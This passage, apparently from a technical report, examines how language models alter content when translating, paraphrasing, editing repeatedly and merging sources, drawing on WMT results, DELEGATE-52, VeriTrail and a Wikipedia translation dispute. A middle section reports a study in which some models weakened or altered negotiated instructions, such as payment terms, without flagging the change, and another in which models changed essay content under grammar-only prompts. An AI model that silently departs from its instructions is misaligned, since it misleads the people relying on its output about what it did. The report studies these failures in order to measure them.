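| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, finishing in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs and matching or beating the human translation in ten of them. The human translators were professionals, but their work had not gone through the rounds of correction that a sworn translation or a published novel gets.

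For English to Korean, WMT used full MQM. The human translation lost 1.9 points per passage, Gemini 2.7, and the lowest-ranked graded system 9.1. The difference between the human translation and Gemini was not statistically significant. A loss of 2.7 points could be one major error in every two passages, or nearly three minor errors in each.

If the 40-claim brief runs to 1,000 words, its translation would contain roughly three major errors on average, at the Ukrainian rate of 0.3 per 100 words. If errors occur independently, the chance that it contains none is e^−3, or about 5%.

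That estimate is probably too pessimistic for a strong system, because the averages include weak systems and the organisers deliberately picked hard texts. Some major errors also make a sentence unreadable rather than false, and a reader would notice those.

By 2026 the strongest models translated about equally well, and much better than smaller ones. For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate the WMT26 test documents, used automatic scores to pick one translation of each document, and entered the selected translations as a system. Human graders scored the picks from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro within about two points of the six strongest entries. They scored the picks from the other five models, which were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, 14 to 17 points below those entries.

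Over the whole collection, annotators marked 1.58 errors per passage, 0.55 of them major. Human translations made from scratch had 1.22 errors per passage, 0.30 of them major, and ranked first overall, although they existed for only some of the language pairs.

Error counts varied widely by type of text. In Kanojia and colleagues' collection, annotators marked 0.57 errors per passage in software text, 1.05 in news, 1.85 in social media posts and 3.16 in speech. Length explains some of the gap, because annotators graded each spoken document as one passage but split software documents into as many as 37. Transcription errors explain some of it too. The speech came with an automatic transcript, but annotators compared the translation with the video, so a misheard word counted as a translation error even if the system had translated the transcript perfectly. A pipeline that corrects its transcripts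 before translating them would avoid those errors, which is a benefit of checking inputs.

### How far to trust the graders

Annotators miss many translation errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled translators regraded English–Russian output from an earlier WMT. They caught 90% of the errors that the WMT annotators had marked, but the WMT annotators had marked only 21% of the errors that the translators found. Many of the additional errors were subtle, but WMT's counts for that language pair may still be several times too low. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues likewise found in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2026) that when an annotator reviews existing marks, most of the improvement comes from finding errors that the first pass missed.

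The scores also vary with the grader. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) asked professional translators to re-rate English–Japanese output from WMT25. Two translators' scores for the same passage differed by 17 to 20 points on average. The human translation had ranked first in the official results, ahead of Gemini, but the new raters put Gemini ahead in all four versions of the experiment. A gap of a few points between a good model and a professional translator is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

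Some official grades look wrong. For WMT25, a translation researcher regraded 40 documents in Serbian and found that the official annotators had missed nonexistent words and marked correct passages as errors. Claude 4's score on those documents fell from 85.9 to 63.2, while Gemini's fell only from 89.3 to 87.4. The researcher could also be mistaken, but a team that relied on the official scores would have thought the two models nearly equal.

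### Which errors are common

WMT's ratings show how serious translation errors are, but usually not their type. Annotators marked 561,481 errors for WMT26, about half of them major, and the published data gives no error type for any of them.

Targeted tests fill part of the gap. Kocmi and colleagues summarise an English-to-Russian test of 465 hand-written items, in which systems had high error rates on technical terms, proper names, and who does what to whom. Tests of sports and legal vocabulary in Icelandic also found frequent problems with terms. A wrong term can be hard to spot because it is often a real word from the same field. The researchers deliberately chose difficult items, so their results show where systems tend to fail, but not how often they would fail in an ordinary report.

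Lost negations must be much rarer in the languages that models handle well. Major errors of all kinds averaged 0.2 per passage into Japanese and 0.3 into Ukrainian, and lost negations can account for only part of that. The same reasoning applies to skipped sentences and to changed numbers or units, such as 40 miles becoming 40 kilometres. But as with Apple's news alerts, even a very low rate can produce regular errors in a busy service.

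The strangest error is the *detached hallucination*, a fluent passage that has nothing to do with the source. The neural translation systems of the late 2010s were known for these, and even a typo or an unfamiliar word could trigger one.

Language models have brought other failures. At WMT25, several models, especially small ones, copied long stretches of the English source into the translation, and some wrote in the wrong language. Anyone who knows what language to expect can easily notice both. A plausible sentence added to an otherwise correct translation is harder to catch. Such additions are still a concern; the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists a test set devoted to hallucinations, unwanted additions and refusals to translate.

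### Languages with little training data

Models make more errors in languages for which they have seen little text, and the choice of model matters more in those languages. In WMT25's human evaluation, the lowest-scoring system for translation into Ukrainian was about ten points behind the best. For translation into Icelandic, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.6, GPT-4.1 68.0, Claude 4 47.8, and a small Llama model 10.5. A team that chose a model because it translated well into Ukrainian might get much worse translations into Icelandic than it expected.

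A model sometimes writes in a neighbouring language that has more training data. In their first selection of translations, Kanojia and colleagues found that 54 of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh were in another language, nearly always Russian, and 63 of 198 meant to be in Belarusian were in Ukrainian or Russian. The automatic quality metrics had scored fluent text in the wrong language above correct translations. These error rates reflect the selection method and the weaker models in the pool, so a strong model on its own should do better. After the researchers penalised wrong-language text, most of the Kazakh and Armenian picks came from GPT-5.5 and Gemini, and both languages were among the team's best results relative to the top entries.

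The Egyptian Arabic results show why a low score needs interpreting. Half of the 18 systems that people graded scored below 4 out of 100, yet annotators marked only 0.4 major errors per passage across all entries. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, instead of the Egyptian dialect. A user who asked for dialect would be right to reject such a text, but its claims might all be correct, and many Egyptian readers would understand them.

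In Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, the best system scored 9.8, and many systems wrote Swahili instead, which belongs to a different language family. Kocmi and colleagues call the translations largely unusable. However, the human translation scored only 9.6, and the four annotators barely agreed with one another, so the test can't show how much of the low score is due to the models. It does show how hard it is to check translations in a language with few available experts.

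Translations can be good even when data is scarce. In Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, Gemini's translation scored 94.9 and the human translation scored 92.6. Another system, which had been among the best for several larger languages, scored 1.7.

### Medicine and law

WMT's organisers chose subjects such as news, stories and social media partly because annotators can judge them without specialist knowledge. WMT's human scores therefore don't cover patient leaflets or contracts, where a single wrong term can do the most harm.

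In a legal translation test at WMT25, systems translated 5,000 sentences from English into Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Llama 4 Maverick did best, but the researchers scored the output with six automatic measures rather than having lawyers assess it. Scores on most such measures barely change when one word changes, even if replacing "shall" with "may" turns an obligation into an option.

Another test used legal terms from the European Economic Area agreement. GPT-4.1 came tenth, although only Gemini clearly beat it when people graded general Icelandic translations. An anonymous online translation service came first on the legal terms but 31st on informal Reddit posts. A general ranking is therefore a poor guide to how well a system translates legal terms. A clinic or law firm that tests a model on its own documents should have bilingual specialists record each error's type as well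 as its severity, so that it can count reversed instructions and wrong doses separately.

### Wikipedia's translated articles

Translation should not change a citation. But in March 2026, Wikipedia editors restricted a group of paid translators after finding wrong citations in their articles. 404 Media describes the dispute in *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*.

The translators worked for the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles into other languages and automates most of the work with language models. Editors found that it relied mainly on contractors in poorer countries, who had instructions to paste articles into popular chatbots. One job posting offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and listed an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their size. According to the posting, the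 association had already published more than 1,500 articles.

A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family, a French noble house, cited a page of a book for the family's origins. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, looked up the page and found that it didn't mention the family. Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list, to avoid picking only the worst cases. Some had swapped sources or gained unsourced sentences. An article on the French Senate election of 1879 had gained paragraphs that cited unrelated material.

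The original articles cited sources, which is an input check of uneven quality because volunteers do the checking. But a footnote supports only the statement it accompanies. If a rewriter translates every sentence perfectly but swaps two footnotes, a reader who follows either one will find no support for the claim. An annotator who graded only the wording could miss this.

The case doesn't give an error rate. Lebleu's sample was small, and 404 Media doesn't compare each faulty passage with the original text, so a few of the bad citations may have been there before translation. It also doesn't separate the chatbots' errors from those the translators introduced or failed to notice. Editors complained that many of the translators had poor English and didn't read through their work.

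Jonathan Zimmermann, the association's founder, acknowledged that errors occur. He said that translators must check their text against the cited sources, that senior editors review samples, and that the association pays by the hour and sets no quota. According to Zimmermann, some of the bad cases came from people who had produced unusually many articles for the hours they worked, which in hindsight was a warning sign. The association has since added a step in which a different language model checks each finished draft against the original for discrepancies and omissions. Zimmermann called the initial results highly effective but gave no figures. He said the second model would supplement human review and that he would prefer the same standards to apply to every editor.

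The editors did not ban the association's translations, but a translator who receives four justified warnings within six months for content that fails verification will be blocked if it happens again. Other editors may then delete that person's contributions without proving each one wrong, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for them. Whoever wants to keep the text therefore has to check it.

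## Estimating what paraphrasing and repeated editing change

Models asked to paraphrase or lightly edit a checked input often do more than the request calls for. They may therefore fail to preserve nearly everything in it, even though rewording doesn't require them to decide what to leave out, as summarising does, or to find equivalents in another language, as translating does. Pipelines also seldom stop at one edit. A brief might go through a plain-language rewrite, a house-style edit and several rounds of revision before anyone outside the team reads it.

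### Edits for grammar

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares models' edits with people's. It uses 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Some prompts asked for a general revision, while others asked only for necessary corrections or only for grammar fixes that left the content unchanged.

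One student wrote that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped the "perhaps", so the conclusion became firmer even though the reason now contradicts it. It also added a claim that tension over the cars would last until production costs fell.

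The researchers converted each version of every essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. This shift was still noticeable when the researchers requested only minimal or grammatical changes. Under the minimal-edit prompt, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns.

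Embeddings reflect style as well as content, so these distances don't give an error rate per claim. The expert's comments may also have prompted some of the new content, but they can't explain all of the change, because the models shifted the essays' emotional language even more without the comments.

All three were small or fast models, and stronger ones may be better at leaving content alone, though a test of current models on a related task gives some reason for doubt. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often each model weakened or altered the instructions without flagging the change. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. In legal tasks, the two Claude models' combined rate was 70.8%.

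A model has more freedom when it drafts text to order than when it rewords it, so these rates don't carry over to paraphrasing. A team that rewords contracts should still test its model for this behaviour, because a softened payment term can look like good drafting to anyone who hasn't seen the agreed one.

### Simplification

A plain-language version of a scientific paper has to depart further from the original. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (2022) sorts errors in simplified text into insertions, deletions and substitutions. An invented sentence can illustrate these: "In adults over 60, the vaccine cut hospital admissions by about a third."

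| Error | Simplified sentence |
|---|---|
| Insertion | The vaccine is safe and cut hospital admissions by about a third in adults over 60. |
| Deletion | The vaccine cut hospital admissions by about a third. |
| Substitution | In adults over 60, the vaccine cut deaths by about a third. |

Annotators also rate severity: 0 for no change or a trivial one, 1 for a change that leaves the main idea intact, and 2 for one that alters it. The deletion above would probably get a 1 and the substitution a 2.

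Some additions are useful, because lay readers need explanations that the original lacks. Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, handle this with sets of facts. If F_src contains the facts in the original, F_gen those in the simplified text and F_imp those that are important for the purpose, the harmful losses are

(F_src ∩ F_imp) \ F_gen

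Besides omitting facts, a simplifier may add important ones that the original lacks, such as a definition of "hypertension". The definition helps the reader, but the input check never covered it, so someone has to check it separately.

In 2025, CLEF, a European forum that runs shared tests of language technology, asked teams to find added and distorted content in simplified scientific texts. *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2 Identify and Avoid Hallucination* (2025) reports that programs can detect these errors with high accuracy, even without access to the original. But without the original, a program can't check whether "a third" should have been "a quarter".

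High accuracy can also mean little when most texts belong to one class. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches*, Marturi and Elwazzan (2025) built a detector that classified 91% of 3,379 texts correctly when it had the source. Their other figures imply that about 90% of the texts belonged to the same class, so a program that always chose that class would have been about as accurate. On a ranking measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.68. It did worse still at naming the type of error. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, was between 0.28 and 0.37 for the four groups of errors.

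Marturi and Elwazzan also had a Llama model repair simplified texts by comparing them with their originals. On one set of 217 summaries, the repair reduced the share of deleted wording from 71% to 31%, but it also undid much of the simplification. The texts grew from about half the original's length to 96% of it, and their estimated reading level rose from eighth grade to roughly the first year of university.

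### A test of repeated editing

In April 2026, researchers at Microsoft released DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that tests how a document changes when a model edits it many times. It has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, Python programming, recipes, fiction and crystallography. A typical environment contains a document of 3,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and some irrelevant files.

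Judging thousands of edits by hand would cost too much, so the researchers made every edit reversible. One instruction might tell the model to split an expense ledger by category, and its partner would tell the model to merge the parts again. If an edit would destroy information, such as the original order of the entries, the instruction has the model record it in a separate file. With s for the original document, t for the edited version and ŝ for the restored one, a round trip is

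s → t → ŝ

A perfect editor would make ŝ equivalent to s. For each field, a program breaks both versions into their parts, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe, and compares them to give a *reconstruction score* from 0 to 100. Each instruction counts as one interaction, so a round trip takes two, and the standard test has 20 interactions. Each later round trip starts from the restored document, with no memory of earlier sessions, but the score always compares the result with the original.

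The researchers tested 19 models. The table shows the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three from OpenAI.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 |

After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 had lost an average of about 25% of the content. Python files were the exception, losing less than 1% on average, according to Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*.

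Models tended to do better on repetitive, highly structured files than on natural prose. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 97.3 on science and engineering files and 89.9 on everyday documents. A checked brief is mostly prose, so the Python result is a poor guide to how well rewriting would preserve the brief.

The score after one round trip doesn't predict later scores well. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had kept 96.8% of the content each time, ten round trips would have left 0.968^10, or about 72%, but it scored 80.9. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives 56%, but it scored 71.5.

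Repetition explains part of the gap, because ten round trips use some tasks more than once. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 finished with 87 when it repeated one pair of edits for all ten round trips, and with 67 when the researchers rotated the tasks. An edit that didn't damage a document the first time tends not to damage it when repeated, but a new kind of edit can damage parts that the earlier ones left intact. A team whose pipeline applies five different edits should therefore test all five in sequence.

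The losses also continued well beyond 20 interactions. After 100, GPT-5.4's score was 58.7 and still falling, though more slowly.

### Length, irrelevant files and tools

To isolate the effect of length, the researchers had GPT-5.4 make the same edits to shorter and longer versions of documents from five fields. At about 1,000 tokens, its score fell from 97.3 after two interactions to 91.4 after 20. At 10,000 tokens, it fell from 90.1 to 59.9. The 40-claim brief would be near the short end of this range, but a full report could easily be at the long end.

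Irrelevant files did more harm as the editing went on. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20. A team that ran only a short test might conclude that it could leave such files in the model's context.

The researchers also gave four GPT models basic tools for running Python code and for reading and writing files. All four scored lower with the tools than without them. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3, and GPT-4.1 from 49.5 to 40.4. Editing with code alone is safer because a program can, for example, sort a thousand rows without retyping any of them, but GPT-5.4 did this for fewer than half of its edits.

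### A few large failures

In individual runs, the document came back almost intact from many round trips but lost 10 to 30 points or more in a few. The average scores make this loss look gradual. The researchers call a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. Such failures account for 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss and 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

Stronger models had fewer of these failures, and had them later. By the end of 20 interactions, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had at least one, compared with 55% of GPT-5.4's and 96% of GPT-4o's. Early results again predicted later ones poorly. After two interactions, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had each failed critically in 14.9% of runs, but after 20, GPT-5 had failed in 71.5% and Grok 4 in 61.1%.

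Critical failures lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 19.2 points per run, averaged over all runs. Only 38% of the runs had one, so the affected runs must have lost about 50 points each. Smaller errors lowered the score by about 3 points per run. Few documents therefore scored near the average of 81.

This affects the estimate that 45% of 40-claim briefs would have no errors, which assumed that errors occur independently. Suppose the rewriter still spoils 2% of claims on average, or 0.8 per brief, but 80% of the damage comes from large failures, a share in line with the DELEGATE-52 results. Suppose also that each large failure spoils ten claims, which is purely an assumption.

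Large failures then have to account for 0.64 spoiled claims per brief, so they hit 6.4% of briefs. The remaining errors strike independently at a rate of 0.4% per claim. A brief is clean if it escapes both:

0.936 × 0.996^40 ≈ 0.80

| | Independent errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of spoiled claims | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Briefs with no spoiled claims | 45% | 80% |
| Briefs with ten or more | 1 in 200 million | 6.4% |

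When errors cluster, more briefs have none, but the damaged ones are much worse. Clustering also makes spot checks more useful. If a reviewer compares ten random claims in each brief with the checked input and recognises every error among them, they will catch 96% of the briefs with ten errors but only 25% of those with one.

Estimating the error rate becomes harder, however. If a team reviews all 1,000 claims in 25 briefs, there is a 19% chance that none of those briefs contains a large failure, and the team would then probably estimate the error rate at about 0.4% instead of the actual 2%. Reviewing ten claims from each of 100 briefs takes the same number of comparisons and would almost certainly find a large failure.

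### Deleted and corrupted content

The researchers also measured how much content went missing and how much came back wrong. They counted the parts of each document before and after a round trip, and called the share still present the coverage:

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − score

For example, if a recipe with 20 ingredients comes back with 18 of them, its coverage is 0.9. If its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.7, deletion accounts for 0.1 of the loss and corruption for 0.2.

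By this measure, deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for the weaker models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The stronger models mostly kept the right number of entries but got some of them wrong.

A simple program can catch many deletions by counting rows, headings or words. Corrupted entries pass that test, so finding them requires comparing each entry with the original. A team that upgrades its rewriter may therefore see fewer errors overall but catch a smaller share of them by counting.

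The counting method is rough because an invented entry can offset a missing one. When the researchers labelled individual failures by type, deletions accounted for 28% of them for Claude 4.6 Opus and 43% for GPT-4o. This difference is in the same direction as the one found by counting, but much smaller.

Looking over the whole document is not a reliable way to find corruption either. When GPT-5.4 rated how closely restored documents matched the originals, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the reconstruction scores among documents of roughly the right length. Model judges tended to overrate documents that looked right but contained serious errors.

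### Limits of the benchmark

After the paper attracted attention, its authors published a clarification on Microsoft's website. Microsoft describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and says it doesn't measure task success or user satisfaction. The test used a simplified set of tools, so the results don't show how a product built for a particular kind of work would perform. Microsoft adds that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. That is plausible, but the clarification gives no figures for them.

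A round trip combines two edits, so you can't tell from the score which one caused the damage. A high score also doesn't prove that the edits were good, since a model that returned the document unchanged would score 100. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 edits. The models had at least attempted 94% of them, but about one in six was only partly done. Partial edits are easier to reverse, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

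DELEGATE-52 requires every edit to be reversible, which is its main limit for a team that paraphrases. No instruction can turn a paraphrase back into the exact sentences it came from. The requirement also excludes most other changes of style, along with summarising and cutting. DELEGATE-52 tests whether reorganising text preserves its content, which is only indirect evidence about rewording.

The scores are also becoming dated. The newest GPT model in the test is from March 2026, well before Claude Fable 5.2 or the GPT-6 models. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7 after 20 interactions, and GPT-5.4 scored 71.5 just 16 months later, so current models probably lose less than the ones in the table. Large failures may still cause most of the damage in newer models, as they did in every model tested, strong or weak. The benchmark is public, so a team can run it on the model it plans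 to use.

### Repeated translation and rephrasing

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, ran longer chains on ordinary prose, using small models with seven to nine billion parameters. A model translated English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, 100 times in a row. One news story reported that a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell off his vehicle on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. With a Llama model translating through Thai, the story changed as follows:

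- After 2 rounds, a single stone slab had damaged a car worth up to £50,000.
- After 10 rounds, a bus had received a $50,000 fine because a large rock fell from it.
- After 50 rounds, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation because a rock struck it, and there had been an explosion.
- After 100 rounds, the compensation went to a small car.

The number 50,000 stayed the same through all 100 rounds, so a program that checked only for matching figures would have approved every version. But the currency, the reason for the payment and the recipient all changed. By the second round, the car was already no longer described as a write-off.

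The researchers measured the drift with FactScore, which checks small facts one at a time, against the original text. On news stories, Llama's score fell roughly four times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. The worst chain passed each text through French, Thai, Chinese and German in every round, with Llama or a Mistral model chosen at random for each translation. After ten rounds, the original text supported about 5% of the facts in the output.

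Using two models didn't protect the text. Through French, the mixed chain did slightly worse than either model alone. Through Thai, it did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone.

The drift also occurred without translation. When the models rephrased English news stories under instructions to preserve the full meaning, factual support declined steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds.

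Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, slowed the drift. When Llama translated through French at a temperature close to zero, factual support dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling. This is probably because a model with almost no randomness gives nearly the same output whenever it receives the same input, so once a text comes back from a round unchanged, it will keep coming back unchanged. The damage from the first rounds remains, however, and a different task or model later in the chain could start the drift again.

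Llama also preserved more when told not to add, omit or modify any detail than when simply asked for a translation. Both experiments used only 30 news stories and one small model. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for summaries of scientific papers to avoid inaccuracies made overgeneralisation more likely, so a stricter prompt should be tested on the actual task before anyone relies on it.

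## Estimating what a synthesis of several sources changes

A rewriter that merges several checked texts has to work out how their contents fit together. A summariser can invent a link between two sentences of one report, but the author's order and wording limit its choices. Notes from different authors have no shared order, may contradict each other, and cite different sources. Checking each note separately does not test how the rewriter will combine them.

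### Links, conflicts and citations

Suppose a research team has two notes, both correct:

> Company X acquired two startups in 2020.

> Company X began expanding into healthcare in 2020.

A model merges them:

> Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare.

Neither note rules out that the startups make accounting software, so the merged sentence has no support, even though every fact in the notes is true.

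A detector could miss this if it carelessly splits the sentence into "Company X acquired two startups in 2020" and "Company X is expanding into healthcare", because it will find support for both halves. Metropolitansky and Larson split a nearly identical claim so that the second part is "these acquisitions were part of its expansion into healthcare", which fails the check.

A writer who merges sources can also mistake two things for one. If one note describes a trial with 412 adults and another reports a 15% reduction in strokes, "a trial with 412 adults found a 15% reduction in strokes" is supported only if both notes are about the same trial. If each note makes 20 claims, there are 400 ways to pair a claim from one with a claim from the other, and the input check approved only the 40 individual claims.

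A synthesis can also hide conflicts between its sources. If one note lists 14 leaks at the waterworks in 2025 and another lists 17, the merged text might include only 17. A check for support could pass that figure because one note supports it, but the reader would never learn about the other. Choosing 17 may be right, because it could come from a later count.

Whether it counts as an error depends on the rule for settling conflicts, which *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) includes in its definition. Metropolitansky and Larson gave their annotators such a rule for news articles. Annotators could use different publication dates to explain a discrepancy, but not an impression that one article was more trustworthy. If there was no clear resolution, they labelled the claim as conflicting. Only 1.6% of their labels were "conflicting", although the articles often approached the same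 question from different perspectives.

Some systems resolve conflicts between sources without keeping a record of them. *IterSynth* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system in which a model alternates between two roles. As the planner, it chooses the next search or gives the final answer. As the synthesiser, it adds new results to a running summary, resolving inconsistencies and filtering out what seems irrelevant. The planner receives only the question and the summary, so if the synthesiser keeps just one of two conflicting figures, the planner has no access to the other. Comparing the answer with the summary wouldn't reveal the missing figure either.

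Citations can become wrong even when the wording stays accurate, as happened in the translated Wikipedia articles. A sentence that draws on two notes needs the citations from both, but the writer may keep only one, drop both, or attach a citation from a third note.

### How VeriTrail traces a claim

Many systems merge sources in stages, so an unsupported sentence in the final text could have entered at any stage. Metropolitansky and Larson developed VeriTrail at Microsoft Research to find the stage where such a sentence entered.

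It represents the whole process as a graph. Each node is a passage from the source, an intermediate summary, or the final output. An arrow runs from one text to another if a step used the first as input to produce the second. The arrows never form a loop, so following them backwards from the final output eventually leads to the source.

VeriTrail checks each claim in the final output as follows:

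1. A model splits the claim into its parts.
2. A model reads the texts that served as direct inputs to the final output and picks out the sentences that bear on the claim. It returns their ID numbers and a summary of what they say. A program looks up the wording by number, so the model can't invent a quotation, though it could still get the summary wrong.
3. A model judges whether this evidence fully supports the claim, doesn't fully support it, or is inconclusive.
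4. If the claim has support, VeriTrail moves back to the inputs of the texts that supplied the evidence. If it doesn't, VeriTrail moves back to the inputs of every text it has just examined, in case it overlooked something.
5. The search ends at the source, or earlier if the claim fails a set number of times in a row.

Suppose the summary of a novel says that a doctor poisoned the mayor. The summaries of part two and chapter nine both support this, but the chapter itself says only that the mayor died after dining with the doctor. VeriTrail would therefore trace the error to the chapter summary. If none of the part summaries had supported the claim, the error would have entered in the last step, when they were combined into the summary of the novel.

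### What VeriTrail caught

Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on two processes. One was hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarised short passages of a book, then repeatedly grouped the summaries and summarised each group until one text remained. They applied this to 22 works of fiction, averaging 118,000 tokens, and extracted 734 claims from the final summaries. About 14% of the claims lacked full support in the book.

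The other process was GraphRAG, which answers questions about large collections of documents. A model extracts entities, such as people and companies, and the relationships between them, then merges the descriptions of any entity or relationship that appears more than once. It writes reports on groups of related entities, drafts partial answers from the reports, and combines these into a final answer. The test used 1,479 news articles and 20 questions. Of the 560 claims in the answers, 26% lacked full support. The graph behind each answer had about 114,000 nodes.

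The table gives each method's detection rate (the share of unsupported claims it flagged) and false alarm rate (the share of supported claims it flagged).

| Method | Books: detected | Books: false alarms | News: detected | News: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping at the first failure | 87% | 17% | 90% | 24% |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three failures in a row | 71% | 4% | 56% | 3% |
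| GPT-4o with the 15 most similar source passages | 70% | 17% | 58% | 10% |
| MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims | 60% | 22% | 43% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the whole source | 31% | 10% | 70% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini with all or most of the source | 18% | 1% | 29% | 6% |

When VeriTrail stopped at the first failure, the average of its detection rate and the share of supported claims it passed was 84.6% for books and 83.0% for news. GPT-4o with similar passages was the best of the other methods, at 76.5% and 74.0%. Two smaller models that judge entailment did worse, and one flagged nearly every news claim. The models in the table are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be much better at reading a whole book for evidence.

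VeriTrail's high detection rate came with many false alarms. Most claims about the books were supported, so even with a 17% false alarm rate, more than half of the flagged claims were supported. Letting the search continue after a failure removed most of the false alarms, because VeriTrail could find support it had missed. But the model also had more chances to accept weak evidence, and the detection rate fell.

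Some of VeriTrail's mistakes involved the kind of link that merging creates. It passed a claim that a character was eager to reunite with her husband Harry, although the evidence showed only that she was eager to see Harry. It also passed a claim that NATO and its member states had supplied weapons to Ukraine, although the evidence covered only the member states. It rejected a correct claim that the novel *Weyward* has three interconnected narratives, because the evidence for the connections is scattered through the book.

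Tracing claims through the intermediate texts wasn't the main reason for the good results on the books. When the researchers kept the tracing but selected evidence by similarity, the method did worse than plain retrieval on the books and better on the news articles. In both cases, tracing adds a record of where the support disappeared.

### Where the support disappeared

| Process | Step | Share of caught errors |
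|---|---|---|
| Books | Summarise a passage | 20% |
| Books | Merge the passage summaries | 47% |
| Books | Write the final summary | 32% |
| News | Extract entities and relationships | 15% |
| News | Merge their descriptions | 9% |
| News | Write reports on groups of entities | 41% |
| News | Draft partial answers | 13% |
| News | Write the final answer | 22% |

A perfect check on the inputs to the last step would have missed 32% of the caught errors in the book summaries and 22% of those in the news answers, because the inputs didn't contain them. If the errors that VeriTrail missed arose in the same proportions, about 4% of all claims in the book summaries and 6% of those in the news answers lost their support in the last step, or around two claims in a 40-claim brief. Checking earlier is still valuable, since most of the errors were present before the last step.

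For the books, the two steps that combine summaries account for about 80% of the caught errors. A model can also get a name wrong while merging, so that 80% may include errors other than false links and mishandled conflicts. Errors from the first step may also be underrepresented, since later summaries leave out much of what earlier ones contain.

The samples were small. Metropolitansky and Larson ran 13 versions of VeriTrail on claims from six of the books and 15 versions on answers to seven of the news questions. Each version contributed an average of 24 correctly caught errors for the books and 32 for the news. The published 95% intervals, 27% to 37% for the books and 19% to 26% for the news, look too narrow because they pool versions that examined the same claims. With 24 separate errors, the 32% for the books would be uncertain by about 19 percentage points in either direction, and with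 32 errors, the 22% for the news would be uncertain by about 14.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote the texts, so the overall error rates are probably higher than those of current systems. The share of errors at each step could also have changed.

### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Deep research systems search the web and write long reports with citations. They usually divide the work among several *agents*, which are models with separate roles and instructions. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three of these systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026, they were the top three open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a public ranking.

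In all three, searchers extract or summarise web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator produces the final report. AI-Q also has a planner, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts the report one chapter at a time before the orchestrator edits it.

The researchers compared sentences from each agent with the material that the agent had received, and assumed that this material was correct. The method therefore measures what each step changed, separately from the errors it inherited. It distinguishes four types of error:

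| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The inputs don't fully support the sentence. | A note on a Google cloud service described a scheduling procedure with invented commands. |
| Uncited input reliance | The inputs support the sentence, but part of that support has no citation. | A sentence about investment software relied on an uncited note. |
| Uncited output | The supporting inputs have citations, but the sentence has none. | A sentence about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter lost its link to the letter. |
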